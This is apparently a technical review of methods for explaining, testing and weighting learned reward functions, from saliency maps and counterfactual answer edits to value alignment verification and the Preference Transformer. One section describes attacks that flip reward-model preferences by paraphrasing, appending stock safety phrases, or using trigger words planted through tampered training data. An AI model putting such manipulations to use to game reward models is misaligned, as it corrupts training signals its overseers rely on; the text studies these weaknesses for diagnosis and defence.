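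*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first paper to apply such methods to reward functions. Its first experiment used an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The agent earned 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received images from before and after each step and was trained on the true rewards for an expert's steps.

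The gradient was large for the second image and small for the first. This was odd because once the agent covers the block, only the first image shows where the block was. The researchers guessed that the network output 0 if a goal block was visible after the step and 1 if not. They tested this guess with handmade images.

| Altered input | Correct reward | Network's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
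| Two blocks, agent covers one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many blocks, agent covers one | 1 | Negative |

The altered inputs confirmed the guess and also corrected it, since the negative value shows that each visible block lowers the reward.

This reward function is wrong, yet it trained good policies even in a grid with two blocks. There it gave about 0 for covering a block and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so covering one was still the best option. It would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the blocks, because the agent would touch that object.

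The second experiment used Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, occlusion maps indicated that the learned reward relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a reward. When the researchers hid the score, the learned reward became much noisier. With the score visible, policies trained on the learned reward earned 712 points, 41% of what policies trained on the true reward earned. When the score was hidden, they earned 540 points, but this was 58% of what policies trained on the true reward earned without the display. These are single averages from a noisy training process, but they don't suggest that hiding the score made the learned reward less effective for training relative to the true reward.

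So the saliency map correctly showed that the outputs would change, but not how this would affect the policy. Potential shaping causes the same difficulty, because it can change a reward's saliency map without changing how the reward ranks policies. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) mentions a possible remedy from Jenner and Gleave, replacing a learned reward with a simpler equivalent before inspecting it.

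Saliency maps also depend on the viewer's interpretation. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used them on game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend using the maps only for exploration, then altering the inputs to test what the maps suggest.

### Editing one feature of an answer

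For a language model, the input to alter is the answer. An engineer who suspects that a reward model favours long answers can shorten one while changing its content as little as possible, then compare the two scores.

Rewriting an answer to change one attribute changes other things too. A language model asked to shorten a text, for example, may also fix its spelling. To correct for this, Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024 to rewrite the answer twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a long answer scores 5.0, a shortened version scores 4.0, and a version lengthened again from the short one scores 4.6. The last two have both been through the rewriter, so the 0.6 difference between them is a better estimate of the effect of length than the original drop of 1.0. The remaining 0.4 comes from rewriting.

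Someone still has to think of a feature such as length before testing it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. The language model receives a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored, and writes several short statements, each naming a behaviour the reward model may have favoured. To test a statement, the researchers rewrite both answers. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. They require both results because a rewriter that improves every text would pass the first test but fail the second.

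Statements that pass both tests then become good examples for training the explainer further, and the rest become bad examples. The table gives the percentage of statements that passed both tests for each of three reward models.

| Source of the statements | FsfairX | Skywork, 1.7B | RM-Mistral, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
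| Qwen3-4B, before training on test results | 32% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training on test results | 48% | 41% | 43% |

Training on the test results helped in all three cases, but more than half of the statements still failed. Some failures may be due to clumsy rewriting. Even so, nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's statements failed, which is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it sounds right. The fidelity score from the previous section does not test a reward model's reasons in this way.

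A statement that passes describes the reward model, and a person must still decide whether the behaviour deserves a reward. He and colleagues chose behaviours that seemed unrelated to quality and added them to answers that people had rejected. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better answer. They report that this made the reward model harder to exploit on reward hacking benchmarks.

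### Edits that should change nothing

If editing two answers doesn't change their meaning or which one people prefer, the reward model should still score the same one higher. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches in three ways for edits that break this rule.

The first is paraphrase, which finds the words to which the reward is most sensitive, has GPT-4o replace them with equivalents, and repeats this until the preference flips. The second adds a stock phrase to each answer. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, a reward model preferred "August 2, 1776" to "July 4, 1776". Its preference switched after the researchers appended a warning about harmful or misleading content to the August answer and an assurance of safety to the July answer. The third applies to models whose training data someone has tampered with so that a trigger word in the prompt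 reverses their preferences.

The paper reports such flips in several reward models, on tests of harmlessness and factual accuracy. Because the edits are interventions, they show that the wording caused the flips. They don't show how often flips happen in ordinary use, because the paraphrasing continues until a flip occurs. The stock phrases may also change a reply's meaning, since a reader who doesn't know the answer might reasonably trust a reply less if it warns that it may be misleading.

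The researchers looked for the cause inside the model using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Edits that flipped a preference activated a distinctive group of these features. Suppressing the group restored many of the correct preferences, which is evidence that the features contribute to the flips. But the researchers chose the features by comparing edited and unedited answers, so suppressing them may not work for kinds of edit that were not in the comparison.

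### Taking the score apart

A typical language reward model ends in one simple calculation. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers h, and the score is

r = w · h + b

where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The list h is itself a sum, to which every layer of the network has added something. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component. If w is (1, −2) and a component adds (3, 1) to h, it contributes 3 − 2 = 1 to the score.

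*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this to two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of answers for each. Each model has 32 layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which processes it. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of pairs.

Nadaf then used *activation patching* to test whether the score depended most on its largest contributors. This method replaces a component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected one, reruns the rest of the network and measures the change in score. For one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three feed-forward blocks contributed most to the score (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the feed-forward block in the first layer had the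 largest effect, 30.3 points.

Across all 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf tested only three pairs per model, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a method that identified the causes of the score should have produced a much higher correlation. Nadaf attributes the low correlations to other parts of the network being able to compensate for a late block but not an early one.

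The patching results also call for caution. A change of 30 points is far larger than the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected answers on helpfulness. Putting one answer's early activity into another probably garbles the text for every later layer. The first layer would then be necessary for the score because later layers need its output to process the text, even if it plays no part in judging the answer.

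A second experiment looked for directions in h that correspond to concepts such as agreement or confidence. Adding the agreement direction to Skywork's internal activity raised the score linearly, which Nadaf presents as causal evidence. But for all six concepts, the slope was 2.8 to 3.0 times the concept's alignment with w, which is roughly what the formula for r gives if one adds a fixed amount of each direction just before the final calculation. Confidence and hedging are also near opposites, yet both directions raised the score. Editing the answers themselves would be a better test of whether the model rewards either one.

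### A driving test for reward functions

An engineer can also check whether the reward function gives the right answers to a few well-chosen questions, without asking which features matter. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driving test. It defines a robot as aligned if the robot's policy is optimal under the human's reward function from every state, and looks for the shortest test that every aligned robot passes and every other robot fails.

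Suppose the hallway robot's reward function gives a, b and c for the three rooms. As with optimal demonstrations, it must favour the walk to A, but now a tie is not enough:

0.81a > b, 0.81a > c and 0.81a > 0

Each condition compares two trajectories. The three conditions test whether the robot's reward favours walking to A over going to B, over going to C, and over waiting in the hallway. No other comparisons are needed. For example, whether to carry on from the corridor to A or turn back for B depends on whether a exceeds b, which the first condition already guarantees.

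These questions cover only the building with A open. If somebody locks A, the robot should go to B, which requires b > c and b > 0. The two buildings together give five conditions, three of which imply the other two.

| Rewards for A, B and C | A over B? | B over C? | B over waiting? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 6, 1 (the user's) | 8.1 > 6 | 6 > 1 | 6 > 0 | Pass |
| 20, 9, 3 | 16.2 > 9 | 9 > 3 | 9 > 0 | Pass |
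| 10, 1, 6 | 8.1 > 1 | 1 < 6 | 1 > 0 | Fail |
| 7, 6, 1 | 5.67 < 6 | 6 > 1 | 6 > 0 | Fail |
| 0, 0, 0 | Tie | Tie | Tie | Fail |

The third function swaps B and C and would have passed the first version of the test. The fourth ranks the rooms correctly but doesn't reward A enough to justify the walk. The last makes every policy optimal, so a robot trained on it might behave well by chance. Brown and colleagues exclude this function by requiring strict preferences.

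If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each question rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the acceptable weights are those left after all the questions. Brown and colleagues needed only two questions for a grid where the robot has to reach a goal without stepping into water.

Passing is conclusive under strong assumptions. The tester must know the human's reward function and the environment. The robot must act optimally for its own reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features the tester uses. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose a robot's rewards are 0 for A, 6 for B, 1 for C and 10 for the lamp that comes on at A, which is not among the tester's features. The walk to A returns 8.1, so the robot passes all three questions, but it then stays in the hallway operating the light switch.

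Brown and colleagues answer that the features can be arbitrarily complex and can include features learned by a neural network. Every reward model with a linear final layer has this form. But the human's preferences would also have to be a weighted sum of the same learned features, and nobody has a way to check that for a language model.

Tests that rest on weaker assumptions give weaker guarantees. If the tester can only watch which action a robot takes in a given state, no finite test is conclusive, because the robot may act differently the next time it is in that state. In a driving simulator, a simulated human first answered up to 100 questions about its preferences, and the researchers built tests from the answers. One test with six questions classified every reward function correctly. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

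### Correcting the explanation

*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) adds a way to repair a reward function that fails this kind of test, which the test alone can't do. The program reports the reward for a chosen state and how much each feature contributed, and a person accepts or rejects the report. If the person rejects it, the program shows reports from two other reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and the person picks the one closer to what they want. The program then updates its reward function and repeats the process.

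In their example, a self-driving car has seen drivers stop for people walking dogs but has never encountered a dog without a person. The data are consistent with stopping for people, only for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If the report gives dogs almost no weight, the person can see the problem before the car encounters a stray dog.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each choice between two random reports halves the set of remaining candidates on average. Seven choices should therefore eliminate about 99% of the original candidates. This assumes that the person always chooses correctly.

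The experiments covered five small simulated tasks. In the tasks with weighted-sum rewards, a standard method that learned only from ranked demonstrations stopped improving after 128 of them, because further demonstrations added no new information. Feedback on the reports improved predictions in situations missing from the demonstrations. Reports that gave only the size of each feature's influence, without its sign, did worse in two tasks. They showed that dogs and lava mattered, but not whether the agent should avoid them or seek them out.

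*Tell me why* (2024) points out that the method also requires features that people understand, which rules out most of what a neural network computes from raw images.

### From the right feature to the right task

A reward function can respond to exactly the feature it should, in the right direction, in every state an inspector tries, and still reward the wrong behaviour because it misuses that feature in other states. The feeding robot described earlier is an example. Its learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth, while the correct reward uses the absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the face, so the two rewards have the same saliency map there and respond identically to every edit. They differ only behind the mouth, where few training trajectories went. Removing irrelevant inputs did not fix the learned reward, because the feature it misused was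 relevant.

The reward function may also lack a feature that matters. In another feeding experiment in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, the researchers hid the position of the food from the reward model. Policies trained on this reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and their success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Inspecting the reward would have shown that it depended on the distance between spoon and mouth, as it should. Policies that also couldn't see the food but were trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information had harmed the learned reward and not the policy's ability to do the task.

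In a third task, a robot scratches a person's itch. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last touch, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all this information but still failed to learn the combination, even with more data and a larger network. Adding an input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened greatly improved the policies. Changing one feature at a time can miss such a failure, because the effect of each feature depends on the others.

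An inspector therefore needs to vary the relevant features together, over the range that a trained policy will reach. The comparisons used for training are a poor guide to that range. When the researchers added errors to the simulated judge's choices, the learned rewards were closer to the true reward on the training data, by EPIC distance, than rewards learned from error-free choices. But they were further from it on the states that policies visited while training on those rewards. For Reacher, a policy trained on the learned reward would have supplied the informative inputs, which are states in which the arm spins at full speed.

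## How do reward models learn which moments of a trajectory matter?

A person watching the itch-scratching robot can see how far it has moved since its last touch, but reports only which of two clips is better. The reward model has to infer from these choices how much each step was worth.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used three-second clips of 100 steps each, so a comparison between two clips covers 200 rewards, which is a lot to infer from one choice. The standard Bradley-Terry model counts every step equally. If it currently gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, training raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip with the same strength, 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip equally strongly. One label therefore can't single out a step, and the model needs many comparisons, in which the same kind of step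 turns up in both good and bad clips, to learn which steps matter.

A reward learned from few comparisons may not distinguish between steps at all. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plot the rewards that a standard model learned for a robot arm closing a box. Within a clip, the learned rewards are almost flat, while the true reward varies a lot. A likely reason is that small differences add up. If every step in the preferred clip scores just 0.05 more than every step in the other, the totals of two 100-step clips differ by 5, and the model predicts the choice with 99% confidence. The paper's explanation is that the loss stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher total, but that can't be quite right, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

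Researchers replace the equally weighted sum of step rewards mainly because a step's reward may depend on what happened earlier, and because people may judge a clip by a few moments in it.

### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the current step. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) presents five simulated tasks with non-Markovian rewards. In one, an agent earns reward for standing in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state records only the agent's position, so a Markovian reward model must give the same reward with or without the key.

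The remedy is to add a *hidden state* h, which carries information forward from step to step:

h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

G = Σ R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

Here δ is the rule that updates the hidden state, and G is the total reward for the trajectory. In the key task, h can be 0 until the agent collects the key and 1 afterwards. Early and colleagues trained networks to predict each trajectory's total reward. On the key task, a network without memory had an average squared error of 7.8, compared with 0.4 for their best design with memory.

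Early and colleagues point out that h can represent something in the environment that the person can see but the state omits, or something in the person's mind, such as a mood that earlier events have changed. The mathematics is the same in both cases.

A policy may need the hidden state too, because an agent that knows only its position can't tell whether to fetch the key or head for the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore gave their agents the learned hidden state as an extra input. Agents that received the exact reward but no hidden state did poorly.

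Kim and colleagues got the opposite result with simulated robots. When they gave the policy one piece of history, the learned reward for the previous step, its average score in a set of mazes fell from 49 to 38, where 100 is expert performance. They suspect that the training algorithm caused the drop, because its settings had been tuned for policies without memory. It may also matter that a single past reward contains little information about history, and that a robot's position and speed already provide most of the information it needs in a maze.

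A history-dependent reward helped more clearly when Kim and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips, where the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has turned. The robot learned the trick from 300 comparisons with this reward, but not with a Markovian one.

### Judging by a few moments

The other reason comes from psychology. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, 1993) describes a study in which people watched short plotless films, ranging from penguins at play to an amputation. They rated their feelings throughout by moving a slider (*From Experience to Memory*, 2019), then gave an overall rating at the end. A weighted average of their ratings at the most intense moment and the final moment predicted the overall rating well. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, but length had no independent effect.

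Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*. If someone rates their feelings during a film as 1, then 8, then 3, the plain average is 4. Averaging only the peak and the end gives 5.5.

The evidence for the peak-end rule itself is strong. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, found that the effect was large, held across the conditions examined, and was stronger than the effects of an experience's duration, beginning or lowest point.

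It is much less clear that the rule applies to people comparing clips of robots. The film viewers rated their own feelings, while a person labelling clips judges how well an agent did. The rule also seems to depend on strong feelings. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites research in three national samples on how people rate an ordinary day. The duration-weighted average of their feelings best predicted their ratings, and they largely ignored how the day ended. For clips of equal length, a duration-weighted average is the same as the standard model's equal weighting. A three-second clip of a simulated ant walking through a maze is probably closer in emotional intensity to an ordinary day than to an amputation.

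Kim and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of Atari players, who took longer to react and moved their eyes more in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. But the players were deciding what to do next rather than rating what someone else had done.

The best support in the paper may be its instructions to the judges, who were the researchers themselves. They were to mark down any clip in which the ant falls over or heads away from the goal, even if it ends up closer to the goal than the ant in the other clip. A single fall can therefore decide the label. A standard model can capture this without importance weights by giving the fall a large negative reward. A separate weight becomes necessary when the same event should count for more or less depending on the rest of the clip. Under the peak-end rule, for example, the 8 in the film is the peak only because no other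 moment is more intense.

### The Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues designed the Preference Transformer, a reward model that gives each step both a reward and an importance weight. Its first part is a small transformer of the kind used in GPT language models. For each step t, it turns that step and all earlier ones in the segment into a list of numbers x_t. A final layer then uses x_t to compute the reward r̂_t, which is a single number, and two more lists of numbers, a *query* q_t and a *key* k_t.

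The final layer compares every query with every key. The *attention* from step i to step t is

a_{it} = exp(q_i · k_t) / Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j)

Dividing by the sum makes the attention from each step add up to 1. The layer uses these numbers to average the rewards, which gives one output for each step:

z_i = Σ_t a_{it} r̂_t

The score for the whole segment is the average of the outputs. Swapping the order of the two sums turns it into a weighted sum of the rewards:

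(1/H) Σ_i z_i = Σ_t w_t r̂_t, where w_t = (1/H) Σ_i a_{it}

H is the number of steps in the segment. The weight of a step is the average attention to it from all H steps. Since the attention from each step adds up to 1, the weights do too. Each weight depends on every query and key, including those of later steps, while the reward r̂_t depends only on step t and the steps before it.

Suppose the hallway robot takes three steps to reach room A, and the model gives these steps rewards of 1, 2 and 6. The attention might look like this.

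| | To step 1 | To step 2 | To step 3 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| From step 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| From step 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

The first row could come from query-key products of 0, 0 and 1.1. Their exponentials are 1, 1 and about 3, and dividing each by their total of about 5 gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The bottom row contains the importance weights, and the segment's score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.2.

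In a second clip, the robot takes the same first two steps and then turns back. The rewards for those steps must still be 1 and 2, because nothing before them has changed, but their weights can differ. If the third reward is −1 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is 0.1 + 1.2 − 0.3 = 1. The model puts the two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the plain sums, so the probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^(−3.2)), or 96%.

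The preference labels train the rewards and the weights together. Training now adjusts each reward in proportion to its weight, so in the first clip it adjusts the reward for the step into A three times as much as the reward for either earlier step. It also shifts weight towards high-reward steps in the preferred clip, which raises that clip's score, and towards low-reward steps in the rejected clip, which lowers its score.

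Kim and colleagues say their formula generalises the standard model and matches it when the reward is Markovian and every weight is 1. But the attention layer's weights always sum to 1, so equal weights are 1/H each, and the score is an average rather than a sum. This makes little difference when all clips are the same length, as they were in these experiments (100 steps), because multiplying the rewards by H gives the same predictions. It would matter for clips of different lengths. If every step has a reward of −1, a two-step clip and a ten-step clip both average −1, although the second took five times as many steps.

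### Training a policy without the weights

Kim and colleagues train the policy on the model's predicted rewards, without the weights. At each step, they feed the previous 99 steps and the current one into the model and keep only the reward r̂ for the current step. The policy then maximises the ordinary discounted sum of these rewards.

The rewards fit the labels only in combination with the weights, which is a problem when a policy is trained on the rewards alone. Suppose one clip has rewards of 5, 5 and 0, another has rewards of 0, 0 and 3, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 in both. The weighted sums are 1 and 2.4, so the model predicts that people will choose the second clip 80% of the time. The unweighted sums are 10 and 3, so training a policy on the rewards alone would favor the behavior in the first clip.

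Whether dropping the weights is a mistake depends on what they represent. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should exploit a cognitive bias such as the peak-end rule if its reward model has learned that people follow it, but they leave the question open. An agent trained with the weights might aim for one impressive moment and a strong finish, and neglect everything else. Dropping the weights would remove the bias. But if people gave a moment more weight because it mattered to the task, dropping the weights would discard part of what they wanted. People's choices alone can't show whether the weights reflect a bias or what matters to the task.

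It is also hard in practice to multiply each step's reward by its weight, because a step has no single weight. The weight depends on what happens later and on which 100-step segment the step is in, and a step in a long trajectory belongs to up to 100 overlapping segments. Kim and colleagues leave the use of the weights in reinforcement learning to future work. They suggest using them to stabilise the training of the policy's value estimates, or to select more informative clips for people to compare.

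### Dividing up a known return

The problem of crediting individual steps is older than learning from comparisons. Some tasks give a reward only at the end, so the agent has to work out which earlier actions earned it. *Return decomposition* trains a second model to predict the return from the sequence of states and actions, then uses this model to spread the return over the steps. The best-known method, RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019), uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a memory.

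One way to spread the return over a trajectory is to reward each step with the change in predicted return. Suppose the hallway robot gets 10 on entering room A, with no discounting, and the predicted return after its three steps is 8, 9 and 10. If the prediction starts at 0, the steps get rewards of 8, 1 and 1. The total is still 10, but most of it now goes to the first step, where the robot chose the corridor over the other rooms. Other methods spread the return evenly over the steps.

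Return decomposition requires a known return, which a comparison doesn't provide. The method of Early and colleagues is closer to return decomposition than to the Preference Transformer, because it learns from trajectories labelled with total rewards from a known formula. It treats the task as *multiple instance learning*, in which a learner gets one label for a bag of items (here, the trajectory) and has to infer a label for each item (each step).

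Early and colleagues tried three LSTM designs. The first predicts only the total reward and takes each step's reward to be the change in that prediction. The second outputs a reward for each step and is trained so that these rewards sum to the total. The third does the same, but also passes the current state and action straight to the part of the network that computes the reward, so the memory only has to store the past. On the key task, all three predicted totals about equally well, but the first had five to ten times the error of the others on the rewards for individual steps. The researchers think this is because its training never involves those rewards. None of the designs has importance weights, so every step counts once and any difference in credit goes into the reward itself.

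### Importance from a world model or an expert

Hindsight PRIOR, introduced in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), measures the importance of each step using a *world model*, a transformer that learns to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. The world model is trained on the agent's own experience, without preference labels. When it predicts what follows a segment, it attends to some steps more than others, and the method uses this attention, averaged over the network's layers, as the importance α_t of each step. Verma and Metcalf reason that people attend only to the parts of a segment they need to judge it, and that the steps that best predict the outcome summarize the segment well.

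Hindsight PRIOR then pushes the reward to follow the importance. Let Ĝ be the sum of the learned rewards over the segment. The training loss is

preference loss + λ × average of (r̂_t − α_t Ĝ)²

where λ sets the strength of the second term. If the rewards are 1, 2 and 6, their sum is 9. With importances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the targets are 1.8, 4.5 and 2.7, so training raises the reward for the second step and lowers the reward for the third. The policy trains on the altered rewards, which means that the importance reaches it directly.

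The second term can't replace the labels. When Verma and Metcalf made λ very large, the agent learned nothing. This is unsurprising, because a reward of 0 for every step satisfies the second term perfectly.

Importance is never negative, so the formula has the awkward side effect of giving every target in a segment the same sign as the total. If a robot stumbles, recovers and goes on to do well, the stumble may be very useful for predicting what comes next, in which case the second term will push the stumble's reward up.

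Gao and colleagues in the 2025 paper on search-based credit assignment take their weights from expert demonstrations instead, and one demonstration is enough. For each step in a labelled clip, their method finds the most similar expert step and measures the distance d_t to it. The weights are

w_t = exp(−d_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/τ)

where τ controls how sharply they favour the closest steps. With distances of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. A very large τ makes them equal. As in the Preference Transformer, the model multiplies the rewards by the weights before it compares two clips. But here the weights are fixed before training starts, and the labels don't affect them.

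These weights suit a successful clip better than a failed one. Suppose the arm copies the expert for two steps and then drops the lid, so the distances are 0, 0 and 3. The weights are then 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If a person rejects this clip because of the dropped lid, training will mostly lower the rewards for the two steps the arm got right. Successful clips that contain the same two steps raise those rewards again, but the dropped lid still has little effect on training.

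Gao, Shi and colleagues also tried the same weights in a loss like Hindsight PRIOR's, which pushes each reward towards its share of the total. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on three robot-arm tasks, with 200 comparisons per task.

| Use of the weights | Sweep | Handle-pull | Dial-turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum in the preference model | 74.8 | 59.0 | 48.4 |
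| Extra loss on each reward | 36.8 | 32.8 | 38.4 |

They think the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. Whatever the reason, how a method uses its weights can matter a great deal, even when the weights are the same.

### Weights for the words in an answer

Language models raise the same problem, since one label covers a whole answer. Much of the work on it builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO treats an answer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The reward it implies for each token is

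β ln(π(token) / π₀(token))

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to that token, and β is a constant. Standard DPO adds these rewards with equal weight.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, get token weights by asking the starting model to act as a judge. The prompt contains both answers without the preference label, and the model must reply with the letter of the better one. Each token's weight is the attention it receives in the last layer when the model gives its verdict. They repeat this with the answers in the opposite order and average the results. They also reset the first token to an average weight, because language models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

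The weights for each answer sum to 1, and the loss multiplies them by the number of tokens. In a four-token answer, weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.4, 0.4, 2.4 and 0.8. Equal weights become 1 each, so the method then reduces exactly to the standard one, unlike the Preference Transformer.

In the derivation of this loss, the weights also multiply the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty is strictest for the most important tokens. This seems backwards if those tokens most need to change. Huang and colleagues defend it by arguing that important tokens dominate the reward and are therefore the most likely to be over-optimised.

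Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, use gradients instead of attention. Although they describe a token as critical if it strongly affects the reward, they compute the gradient of the language model's score for its most likely next token. This measures how much each token affects what the model would write next, which may have little to do with why a person preferred the answer.

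Because gradients are noisy, Yang and colleagues mix them with a bell curve centred on the middle of the answer. They cite evidence that language models neglect the middle of a text, and the curve is meant to correct this. The curve is only 14% as high at either end as it is in the middle. If an answer works through a sum and finishes with the result, the curve gives the result little weight, which is the opposite of what the peak-end rule would suggest.

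The table compares all these methods.

| Method | Source of the credit for each step | Do preference labels train it? | Effect on the policy's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference Transformer | Attention between the steps of the segment | Yes | Indirect: weights shape the learned reward, then drop out |
| Return decomposition | Model that predicts a known return | No | Direct: replaces the delayed reward |
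| Multiple instance learning | Recurrent network fitted to total rewards | No | Direct: the credit is the reward |
| Hindsight PRIOR | Attention in a world model | No | Direct: pulls the reward towards the importance |
| Search-based weighting | Distance to the nearest expert step | No | Indirect: weights shape the learned reward |
| Attention weights for tokens | Attention of the starting model as a judge | No | No separate reward; weights enter the policy's loss |
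| Gradient weights for tokens | Effect on the next token, plus a bell curve | Not directly | No separate reward; weights enter the policy's loss |

Only the Preference Transformer learns its weights from people's choices. It can therefore pick up a pattern of importance that nobody anticipated, but only those choices constrain its weights. Hindsight PRIOR, search-based weighting and the token methods each assume that something else, such as similarity to an expert, indicates what matters to people. If that assumption is wrong, collecting more comparisons won't correct the weights.

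## Do learned importance weights identify the decisive moments?

A step in a clip can matter because it changed how the run turned out, because it swayed the person judging the clip, or because it changed the reward model's score. These can be three different steps, so each claim needs its own test, even when the Preference Transformer gives one step five times the weight of the others.

### One walk, three decisive steps

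Suppose a motion sensor switches on a light halfway down the corridor to room A. The user prefers clips that end in A, and decides by looking at the last frame. In the training clips, the light comes on only during walks to A, and the reward model has learned to reward the light.

| Step | What happens | What the step decides | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The robot turns into the corridor instead of entering B | The outcome | Restart the run from the hallway with a different action |
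| 2 | The corridor light comes on | The model's score | Turn off the light in the model's input and compute the score again |
| 3 | The robot enters A | The user's judgement | Show the user the same clip with a different ending |

Sending the robot into B at step 1 ends the run there. At later steps the robot can only pause or turn back, and its policy will then take it to A anyway. The test result depends on which action replaces the original one. A pause at step 1 would also only delay the robot's arrival at A, so an engineer who tried only pauses would find no decisive step.

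An importance weight need not match any of the three. In the Preference Transformer, the weights add up to 1, so a clip's score is a weighted average of its rewards, and removing a step changes the score only if that step's reward differs from the weighted average of the others. Suppose three steps have rewards of 2, 6 and 4 and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which gives a score of 4. If we remove one step and rescale the other two weights to add up to 1, the score becomes 4.5 without step 1 and 3.5 without step 2. It stays at 4 without step 3, even though that step has three times the weight of either of the others.

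In general, removing step t lowers the score S by

w_t (r̂_t − S) / (1 − w_t)

This assumes that the other rewards stay the same. In the real network, removing an early step would also change the later rewards and all the attention, so measuring the effect requires running the network again.

### Two clips from a maze

Kim and colleagues claim that their weights capture the events critical to the human decision. Their main evidence is a plot of the learned reward and the weight over two clips from AntMaze, in which a simulated ant has to reach a goal. In the successful clip, the weight spikes when the ant turns right towards the goal. In the failed clip, it spikes when the ant flips over. The reward instead rises as the ant gets closer to the goal and falls when it flips.

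This is weak evidence, though it is the result one would hope for. The researchers supplied the preference labels and decided which events counted as critical, and they don't report marking those events before they looked at the curves. A three-second clip of an ant contains many candidates, such as turns, stumbles, collisions and bursts of speed. If such events fill 40 of the 100 steps, a spike at a random step will land on one 40% of the time, and random spikes in two such clips will both do so 16% of the time.

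The ant's orientation also changes quickly when it turns or flips, so a network that attended to any sudden movement would produce the same two spikes regardless of what people preferred. One could test this by retraining the model on the same clips with the labels shuffled. If the spikes still appeared at the same moments, they were not caused by people's preferences.

The policy scores look more impressive. The table shows their averages over four AntMaze datasets, using labels from people and from a scripted judge. A score of 100 matches expert performance.

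| Reward used for training | Human labels | Scripted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 50.00 |
| Reward network without memory | 20.16 | 26.31 |
| Recurrent reward network (LSTM) | 24.29 | 38.97 |

Policies trained on the built-in reward scored 58.79, so the Preference Transformer came much closer to that score than either baseline. But the policy never receives the weights, and the Preference Transformer differs from the baselines in its architecture as well as its weighting. Separating the effects of architecture and weighting would require testing a version that keeps the transformer but gives every step equal weight. Kim and colleagues don't include one in the paper or its appendices.

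The scripted column suggests that the weights are not the main reason for the improvement in these mazes. A scripted judge adds up the rewards with equal weight, so there are no unequal weights to discover, yet the Preference Transformer still beat both baselines by at least 11 points. Kim and colleagues think it uses the history to learn a better-shaped reward, which could also explain the improvement with human labels.

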